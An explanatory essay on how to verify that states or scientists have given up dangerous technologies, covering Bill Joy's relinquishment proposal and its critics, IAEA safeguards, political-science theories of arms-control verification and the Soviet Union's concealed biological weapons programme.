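# Verifying that dangerous technologies have been given up, and codes of conduct for scientists as a remedy

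## What is relinquishment, and what did Bill Joy propose?

Relinquishment is a decision to stop developing a technology, or never to start, because the people deciding judge it too dangerous. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in this way in 1969. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for similar restraint in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). He argued that someone would have to verify that the work had stopped, and that this would require scientists to accept a code of ethics and speak up about violations.

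Arms control specialists divide such a check into monitoring and verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. For example, the United States and Russia photograph each other's missile bases from satellites and send inspectors to visit them. In the first eleven months of New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, American teams made 16 inspections in Russia and Russian teams made 17 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping its commitment. Edward Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* places this judgment at the political level, and notes that inspectors in the field may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Everyday usage doesn't separate the two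 terms, and neither does the official definition in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), which treats collecting information as part of verification. The distinction matters because two governments can look at the same photographs and disagree about what they prove.

Enforcement is the action others take against a party that has broken its commitment. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Council had still taken no action when Ifft wrote.

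A technology is dual-use if it serves both permitted and prohibited purposes. As Ifft points out, any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, so the ability to make them is not evidence of a violation. A code of conduct is a written statement of how members of a profession should act, and here the term includes oaths. One oath for scientists and engineers, from the Institute for Social Invention in London, begins "I vow to practice my profession with conscience and dignity". The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* quoted it after Joy suggested at a conference in Maine that all scientists swear a similar oath.

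### Why Joy wanted to stop

Joy worried most about self-replication, because an organism or machine that copies itself can spread far beyond the place where someone released it, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, conducted by Casey Walker, he compared the danger to influenza, which takes over part of the body to copy itself and spreads from person to person.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned of a different disaster from each of the three fields. Genetic engineering could give someone the power to make a plague, by accident or on purpose. Nanotechnology could produce what its enthusiasts called "gray goo". Eric Drexler, whose books had popularised the field, had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. Robotics could lead to intelligent machines, which Joy thought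 possible by 2030, and then to machines that built improved copies of themselves and displaced humanity.

Joy also thought that far more people would be able to cause such disasters. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale work. In a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), he said the new technologies were likely to be small, portable and usable by small groups. In the *Wired* essay he went further, writing that knowledge alone would be enough, and coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also doing most of the work on these technologies, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century. Joy told Walker that he feared a film-style megalomaniac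 less than an ordinary business venture that ended in a disaster nobody had foreseen.

If Joy was right about replication, verification has to meet a higher standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has usually called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. That standard allows small violations to go undetected, since a few hidden missiles among hundreds may change little. But one hidden laboratory working on a self-replicating agent could matter as much as a whole programme, and a response after the agent's release might come too late.

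Joy considered the alternatives before settling on relinquishment. Some people had suggested colonising space, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the danger might travel with the colonists. Others proposed defensive shields, such as Drexler's nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, whose machines would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a shield from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere. He also rejected shields against engineered organisms and robots, arguing that nobody could build them in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. In the interview with Walker he added that a defence must stop every virus, including those that nobody has seen yet, because an attacker needs only one to get through.

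Joy concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He conceded that this went against a long-standing belief in open inquiry, but argued that a danger of extinction was reason enough to re-examine that belief.

Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a "shining example" that relinquishment was possible. The United States had acted alone and set no conditions. By Joy's account, it acted out of sensible self-interest. It reasoned that creating these weapons would take enormous effort, but others could then copy them easily, and they might end up with hostile states or terrorists. The country would therefore be safer if it never did the pioneering work. Governments then wrote the renunciation into two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons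 Convention of 1993. Joy hoped that each success would help build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

In Joy's example, the state expected to be safer without the weapon whatever its rivals did, so it had no need to verify anything before it stopped. Joy passed over this point. Verification becomes necessary when one party's restraint depends on another's, as it does under a treaty, and there the biological record is much less encouraging. The Soviet Union joined the BWC and secretly went on making biological weapons, which Joy's essay does not mention.

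### The passage on verification

Joy discussed verification in five paragraphs near the end of a long essay. He called it "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and was encouraged by the work already done for the BWC and other treaties. He then stated that the difficulty of verifying relinquishment is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones. Joy offered no way to measure either difficulty, so his rule can only be used to rank cases. The more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, the harder verification is, and the more the inspected party has to disclose to show the difference.

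Joy first applied the rule to nuclear weapons. In 1945, he wrote, the commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable. Bomb tests are hard to hide, radioactivity is easy to detect, and governments could keep military research inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had none of these advantages. Their commercial and military uses did not divide clearly, and it was hard to imagine anyone confining the research to government sites when there was so much money to be made from it.

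A panel of experts from sixteen governments, including the United States, Russia and China, later agreed on something close to Joy's rule. In a report published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the panel accepted that for some activities, including the development of dual-use items, efforts to violate an obligation "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit". An inspector may miss the work, or see it but be unable to show that it is forbidden.

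Because the new technologies were commercial, Joy concluded that enforcing relinquishment would require a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical facilities. The comparison is odd, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate when Joy wrote and still has none.

Joy expected resistance to the regime. Inspectors would need access to private activity and valuable company secrets, and people would object to losing privacy and freedom of action. Joy considered the critical issue to be making the necessary transparency acceptable in a world of proprietary information. His only suggestion was "new forms of protection for intellectual property", which he did not describe. The UN panel also asked for a balance between verification and commercial secrecy, and included national security among the things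 governments may legitimately want to protect.

Joy then wrote that verifying compliance would also require scientists and engineers to adopt "a strong code of ethical conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath", and to have the courage to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". He presented this as an answer to the physicist Hans Bethe's call for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

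The proposal gives scientists two duties. They must refuse to do forbidden work, which makes a violation harder to carry out, and they must report it, which gives verifiers information that a satellite or a visiting inspector might never get, such as the purpose of an experiment that looks innocent from outside. The essay's account of the atomic bomb explains why Joy cared about refusal. After Germany surrendered in 1945, some physicists thought the project should perhaps stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for going on, and the work continued. Joy put this down largely to momentum and quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the bomb fell on Japan because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

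Joy did not say who would write the code, who would receive a report, or what would protect the person making it. In May 2000, according to The Harvard Crimson, he stopped short of proposing a body to govern technology. Later, according to the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT*, he suggested that businesses doing risky research should have to insure against catastrophe, and that guilds of scientists should have the authority to restrict access to dangerous ideas. He told John Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay just before it appeared, that he doubted whether anyone could rein in development in the commercial world.

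### Kurzweil's narrower limits

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared the fears about self-replication and said that he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology to give up.

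He thought giving up a whole field was unworkable. Nanotechnology, for instance, came from an industry-wide trend towards smaller components, and many unconnected projects were pursuing it for different ends. The dangerous knowledge was also hard to separate from treatments for cancer and other diseases. A broad ban would seriously harm the country or company that obeyed it, and it would push the research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

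Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular designs. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build physical entities able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating machines that carry their own copying instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so a machine cut off from the server could not multiply. Kurzweil admitted that this is impossible in biology, where every organism carries its own code. Alongside these limits, he wanted professional ethical guidelines, regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

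Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. They replicate, and people had feared that they would destroy the networks, but defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone by saying that society would respond far more intensely to replicators that did.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the word "relinquishment" suggests. Joy wrote of giving up "certain" technologies but never listed them, and both men wanted to rely partly on professional ethics. Kurzweil's version would allow most legitimate research. By Joy's own rule, though, it may be harder to verify, since a laboratory building permitted nanomachines would have much the same equipment and staff as one building forbidden ones. Kurzweil did not explain how anyone would tell them apart. The philosopher Max More, who had answered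 Joy that May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), expected less cautious developers to refuse even narrow limits, and argued that partial relinquishment would leave responsible people without defenses.

### McGinnis's two objections

Ten years later the law professor John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, applied the argument to artificial intelligence and rejected it on two grounds.

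McGinnis claimed that nobody could verify a ban on AI research. In his view, international institutions already could not verify a ban on making nuclear weapons, and AI would be much harder. A nuclear bomb uses relatively few technologies, and building one takes infrastructure and money that few groups other than states have. There are many possible routes to AI, with more to be discovered, and McGinnis thought that people could do the research in a garage or at institutions no richer than a college. For the same reason, he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. He argued that if the United States stopped anyway, hostile states would have a greater incentive to go ahead, and he wanted it to fund research on safe AI instead. His objection depends on what AI research costs and what equipment it needs, both of which can change.

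McGinnis also thought the oath would fail. He expected many governments to forbid their scientists to honour it, because advances in computing matter so much to national defence. He argued that many scientists would refuse to swear because they did not share Joy's forecasts, and that those who did swear would be tempted by the rewards of private industry. Even sincere scientists would struggle to comply, he thought, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run. The idea still has supporters. Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes a Hippocratic oath for AI engineers, reasoning that they have more actual power to shape the technology than the companies that employ them.

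McGinnis described Joy's oath as a promise only to avoid research that could lead to machines displacing humanity, leaving out the duty to report violations that Joy had also asked for. Some of his objections are weaker against an oath that includes this duty. An engineer who doubts Joy's forecasts could still report a breach of a ban her country had signed, without having to predict the course of science. The objection about government pressure is no weaker, because a state that will not let its scientists refuse secret work has at least as much reason to stop them from revealing it.

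## Why is it hard to show that a research programme has stopped?

Joy thought verifying relinquishment was difficult but possible, while McGinnis thought it was impossible for AI. Neither spelled out what an inspector would have to establish, but nuclear inspectors have had to work this out in practice. A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons gives them a declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. The declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

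The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) called this its right and its obligation, and gave the aim as "credible assurance" that the state has not diverted declared material and has no undeclared nuclear activities. To check correctness, inspectors go to the places the state has listed and count, weigh and measure what is there. To check completeness, they have to establish that undeclared activities do not exist, without a list of places to look. Finding one hidden workshop would prove the declaration incomplete, but searching a thousand empty buildings would not prove it complete, because the workshop could be in the next one.

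The agency's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains that this means the agency has found "no indication" of diversion, misuse of facilities or undeclared work. The strength of that evidence depends on where the inspectors looked and how thoroughly. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both standard inspections and the extra access required by an agreement called an Additional Protocol. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The European Union (2026) still counted 75, with evaluations under way for 63 more.

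The IAEA was late to search for undeclared work. After inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the agency spent several years developing better ways to detect clandestine activity. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should check whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the agency's legal authority to check for completeness against later challenges.

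Inspectors need continued access even to check that a country's declarations are correct. In January 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran the previous June, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned Iran that it needed declarations and access. Without them, it could not conclude that even Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). A second round of strikes began in February, and the agency stopped verification in Iran after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). By June the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026), an Associated Press report in Dawn. Bombing can destroy equipment, but in Iran it left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

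### Why research is harder to check than a stockpile

Research is harder to check than a stockpile because inspectors cannot count what goes into research and what comes out. At a uranium plant, they can compare the uranium entering with the uranium leaving and investigate any shortfall.

Research also takes up less room than production. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production needs reactors and enrichment or reprocessing plants, which are large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Inspectors would therefore need far more access to police the weapons work with the same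 confidence.

It is even harder to show that biological weapons research has stopped. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, found that most biological weapons programmes were small and sat inside larger defensive projects. A scientist studying a natural outbreak grows and experiments with pathogens much as a weapons scientist would. A few big programmes did have features that were clearly not medical, such as stockpiles of pathogens and vehicles for delivering them, but those features appear late, when much of the research is already finished.

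Scientists also keep their knowledge after a programme ends, even if their government destroys its cultures and equipment in front of inspectors. After dismantling its weapons programmes, Iraq kept the people it would have needed to restart them. Coe and Vaynman argue that the more proficient a state is, the more closely others must watch it, because a secret effort is more likely to succeed quickly. By that reasoning, a country that has given up a technology needs closer monitoring than one that never had it, for at least as long as its expertise lasts.

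The same problem appeared in ordinary factories after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery meant for war material. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian goods and arms. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development, according to the history that Vaynman and Volpe cite. Inspectors had to keep returning unannounced to check that factories had not secretly converted to arms production, and Germany tolerated this because it had lost the war.

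### An illustrative search

A search for hidden research can be slow, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a country has 400 laboratories, and a forbidden programme is hidden in one of them. Inspectors visit 40 laboratories a year, chosen at random. If they visit the one with the programme, they recognise it half the time. They also raise a false alarm in 2% of their visits to the other laboratories.

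- The chance that they visit the guilty laboratory in a given year is 40 ÷ 400, or 10%.
- The chance that they visit it and recognise the programme is 10% × 50%, or 5%.
- The chance that they miss it in a given year is therefore 95%. The chance that they miss it ten years running is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 60%. They have about a 40% chance of finding it within ten years.
- On average, 39.9 of the 40 yearly visits go to innocent laboratories. At 2% each, these produce about 0.8 false alarms a year, against 0.05 true ones.
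- The share of alarms that are true is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%.

So the inspectors will probably fail to find the programme in a decade, and about sixteen of every seventeen alarms they raise will be false. The 40% chance of detection is also too high, because it assumes that the result of each visit is independent of the others. A laboratory that has fooled inspectors once can probably fool them again with the same disguise. If half of all possible disguises always work, the ten-year figure drops to about 33%, and it can never exceed 50%, however long the inspections continue.

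A decade without a discovery is also weak evidence of innocence. Take a rival government that begins by thinking it equally likely that the country has one hidden programme or none, and suppose that follow-up visits clear up every false alarm. After ten years in which inspectors find nothing, the rival should still put the chance of a hidden programme at about 37%. (An undetected programme now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and no programme has a weight of 0.5. The first is 37% of the total.)

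Visiting all 400 laboratories every year would raise the yearly chance of detection to 50%, but it would also produce about eight false alarms a year. Only 6% of alarms would be true, as before, because true and false alarms would increase in proportion. Only better tests, or a tip about where to look, would improve that share. Every year, 399 innocent laboratories would have to admit inspectors and risk exposing any commercial or military secrets they hold. Political scientists have built two theories around that burden.

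### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so that label alone cannot explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They instead place technologies on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military work from civilian work. Observers judge it by a technology's physical features, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. States need more monitoring when distinguishability is low, as Joy's rule would suggest.

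Integration is how widely a technology is used across the civilian economy and the armed forces. It can be judged by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread. When integration is high, an inspector checking for one thing also sees many others. Checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones, for instance, could expose the design of valuable commercial power systems and show an enemy which factories to bomb in a war.

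Vaynman and Volpe placed 24 military technologies among the four combinations of the two scales. Some technologies changed position over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 cases: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Inspections would expose secrets, but states need fewer of them. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
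| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections and can often tolerate them. 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology since 1953 |

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify as the missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits.

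Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But nuclear technology is niche, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but they worried only about the nuclear industry, and West Germany accepted the inspections.

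Military and civilian uses of biotechnology have always been hard to tell apart, but the technology was niche until the middle of the twentieth century. Vaynman and Volpe date its spread from the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, though commercial use took off only after scientists learned to modify genes in 1973. By 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Because it is now widely used and its uses are still hard to tell apart, modern biotechnology falls in the dead zone. So do anti-satellite weapons, over which three rounds of superpower talks failed between 1978 and 1989, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

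The dead zone has one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions. Vaynman and Volpe rate this case as only "moderate" support for their theory. They suggest that the United States signed partly because it saw little military value in biological weapons and expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat.

A larger doubt is that the two scales do not separate chemical from biological technology. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is niche in the armed forces but widespread in the civilian economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology among the cases where agreement is possible and modern biotechnology in the dead zone, based on how the negotiations went. The chemical industry accepted inspections, partly because governments already regulated it heavily and it had few secrets left to lose,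 while biotechnology companies fought them. That account is plausible, but nobody could have predicted the outcome from the two scales. Five cases are also a small basis for a law about which agreements always fail.

Another problem with applying the scheme to relinquishment is that Vaynman and Volpe studied complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Missiles became easy to distinguish largely because of where armies deployed them, but a research programme has not yet deployed anything. At the research stage, even a technology from the top row of the table may look like one from the bottom row.

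### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms when both sides could save money by doing so. They think the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can always let the other side see what it is doing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro had argued that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, watching every possible site continuously, could have satisfied the United States at a small fraction of the cost of a war. On this view, states could prove they have stopped, but are deterred by what else the inspectors would see.

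Their model has two states. One can secretly invest in arms. The other can respond with force or an arms race, or it can offer concessions in return for restraint. An investment costs *k* and succeeds in any one round with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability *τ*. A deal can hold without inspections only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

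*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. *G* is what the cheat gains by arming, compared with what it gets if caught. *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, because cheating is discovered either when it succeeds or when the monitor detects a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

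With no discounting and made-up values of 0.1 for *λ*, 10 for *S* and 1 for *k*, a *G* of 50 turns the condition into 1 + 9*τ* ≥ 4, so the monitor must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If *G* is 90, it must detect at least 78%. At 5% a year, the laboratory inspectors described above would deter nobody in either case. Relinquishment sets a limit of zero, and Coe and Vaynman note that such a limit on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few secret bombs matter more when nobody else has any.

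If a rival's satellites and spies cannot reach the required level, the state can raise *τ* by opening itself to inspection. But inspectors may learn where its defences are weak, and if they learn enough, the monitoring state will do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the bargain. A workable deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal only whether the state is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat.

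They test this on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Between the wars, governments limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They did not limit armies or air forces. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

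The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows how the trade-off can be eased. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final arrangement gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, uses the term "demonstrable control" for the inspected side's ability to confirm for itself what the equipment collects. She warns that a more powerful sensor without such control can make agreement less likely, because it is also more useful for spying.

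The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose at some point in each race, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The case studies are persuasive about what officials feared, since many of the quotations come from internal government papers, but they are less decisive about causes. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile limits of the 1970s to better satellites. In another paper on the same negotiations, Vaynman and her co-author Volpe agree that satellites helped the two sides monitor compliance, but put more weight on the fact that military missiles and space rockets had themselves become easier to tell apart.

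### What the theories leave out

Neither theory explains whether a state wants restraint. Coe and Vaynman assume that, without a deal, the arming state would find it worthwhile to arm. They set aside as uninteresting the case where it would not, because no deal is needed. Yet the American renunciation of biological weapons, Joy's "shining example", is such a case. A state in that position may still want to convince a suspicious rival that it has stopped. The model leaves out this problem because the rival in it already knows everything about the state except whether it is secretly investing.

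A state may also want no limits at all. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Vaynman and Volpe hold such motives constant to isolate the effect of technology. That is reasonable for their purpose, but negotiations over a technology in the dead zone may have failed for some other reason.

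Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces false alarms. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. In the laboratory example most alarms are false, so a government that punished every alarm would mostly punish the innocent. It would have to investigate further, which requires more access.

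Finally, in both theories the state decides and discloses. But Joy feared companies and small groups, and a government cannot declare their programmes if it does not know about them.

### Who decides what is adequate?

Since no inspection system is certain to catch every violation, someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. The American standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond does not specify what counts as significant or how confident the government must be. Measurements can narrow the range of sensible answers, but choosing among them still takes judgment.

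By early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating for years over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

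The American number had a technical basis. William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *260. Memorandum for the File*. He thought other information might eliminate as many as half, leaving at least 20 to 25. Seven inspections would cover about a third of those, and three would cover about one in seven. But seismology doesn't show that a one-in-three risk of inspection would deter cheating where a one-in-seven risk would not. That depends on how badly the Soviet Union wanted to test and what it would suffer if caught.

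The number of inspections the United States wanted had also changed. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* reports that it suggested 20 in 1960. In late 1962 its chief negotiator, Arthur Dean, mentioned a figure to a Soviet deputy foreign minister in informal conversations without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, but the Soviets understood two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting the "offer", as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The State Department's *162. Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that in January 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Nikolai Fedorenko, told Foster that the earlier American quota plainly "had no foundation", since Washington had just cut it in half. His criticism was only partly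 fair, because seismology had improved in the meantime. Still, when promising results arrived in July 1962, Washington's official position was that they had not yet led it to reduce the number of inspections, according to the State Department's *209. Editorial Note*.

Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. This is the transparency-security trade-off, but it does not easily explain why three inspections would be safe and seven would not. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, considered other explanations in *286. Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. Khrushchev might be bargaining hard, might be unable to go above three for internal political reasons, or might not want a ban at all. Wiesner wrote that the Americans had considered falling back to five or six but had no evidence that the Soviets would accept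 it.

Daley concludes that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. He adds that people can exploit real uncertainty. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a full ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. Both sides had technical arguments, but the evidence alone did not determine how much proof either side should require.

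The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. According to an official history by the US arms control agency, ACDA (2025), the United States and Britain also asked for seven automatic seismic stations in April 1963, while the Soviets had offered three. The two sides still had to agree on how inspections would work. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Within three weeks the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but did not provide for inspections. It left underground testing legal, and that August the United States began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

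## What happened when states said they had stopped?

The governments that signed the 1963 test ban did not need inspections because they could detect most of the prohibited explosions from a distance. The BWC also went without inspections, although satellites cannot show what a laboratory is growing. In the following decades, three governments claimed that they had no forbidden weapons programme or had ended one. The Soviet Union was lying. Iraq lied for years, and few governments believed it when it finally told the truth. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons until it had destroyed them, and then persuaded inspectors that they were gone.

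### The Soviet Union

At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, and a few months later it signed the BWC. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to a new organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives 47 non-military sites and five military ones, with about 70,000 staff, a figure that comes from a single defector.

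The programme was also well suited to concealment. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to begin mass production if war approached. Together they could have started making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order. Until then, an inspector would have found mostly idle fermenters, which vaccine factories also have.

In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told the other BWC members that his country had no biological weapons and did no research to produce them. The next year the Soviet Union reported five laboratories run by its defence ministry (Leitenberg 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*). Those laboratories existed, but the report omitted a second network under nominally civilian agencies, which came to light only in 1989 through a further Soviet declaration and a defector.

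Western governments already had one strong clue from April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not easily disprove this because livestock catch anthrax naturally and people can catch it from their meat. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC every year from 1984, but this had little effect.

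That changed in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist from a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The fullest account of what followed is a chapter in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group on verification. The chapter's author, a British microbiologist, went on every visit it describes. Intelligence agencies had been collecting evidence for years, but Pasechnik's was the first credible and detailed enough to make presidents and prime ministers act. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister up to fifteen times in fourteen months. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Leitenberg found from Politburo papers that he knew about it.

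Gorbachev let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The team chose places that Pasechnik knew well. But the two sides spent so long negotiating the terms that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors saw chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, which were hard to explain as medical research, but they found no weapons.

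Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, took part in these visits on the Soviet side. After he defected to the United States in 1992, he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. The inspectors were well briefed and had left with strong suspicions, but they needed an insider to confirm what they had seen.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin made the first official admission in January 1992, when he spoke of "a lag in implementing" the convention. In April he banned the work by decree and appointed a general, formerly deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, to oversee the ban. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced the admission out of Yeltsin, while VERTIC gives the visits some of the credit.

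### Why the Trilateral Agreement failed

More defectors reported that work was continuing after the decree, and in September 1992 Britain and the United States pressed Russia into the Trilateral Agreement. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, and the other two countries accepted visits in return. The agreement also set up working groups on past programmes, scientific exchanges and the conversion of weapons plants, but only the visits took place.

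British and American teams visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three, they found signs of large-scale biological work since 1975, such as production halls in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. Two of these plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia defined a "site" by legal ownership, so the teams could inspect those organisations only if they gave up a visit elsewhere.

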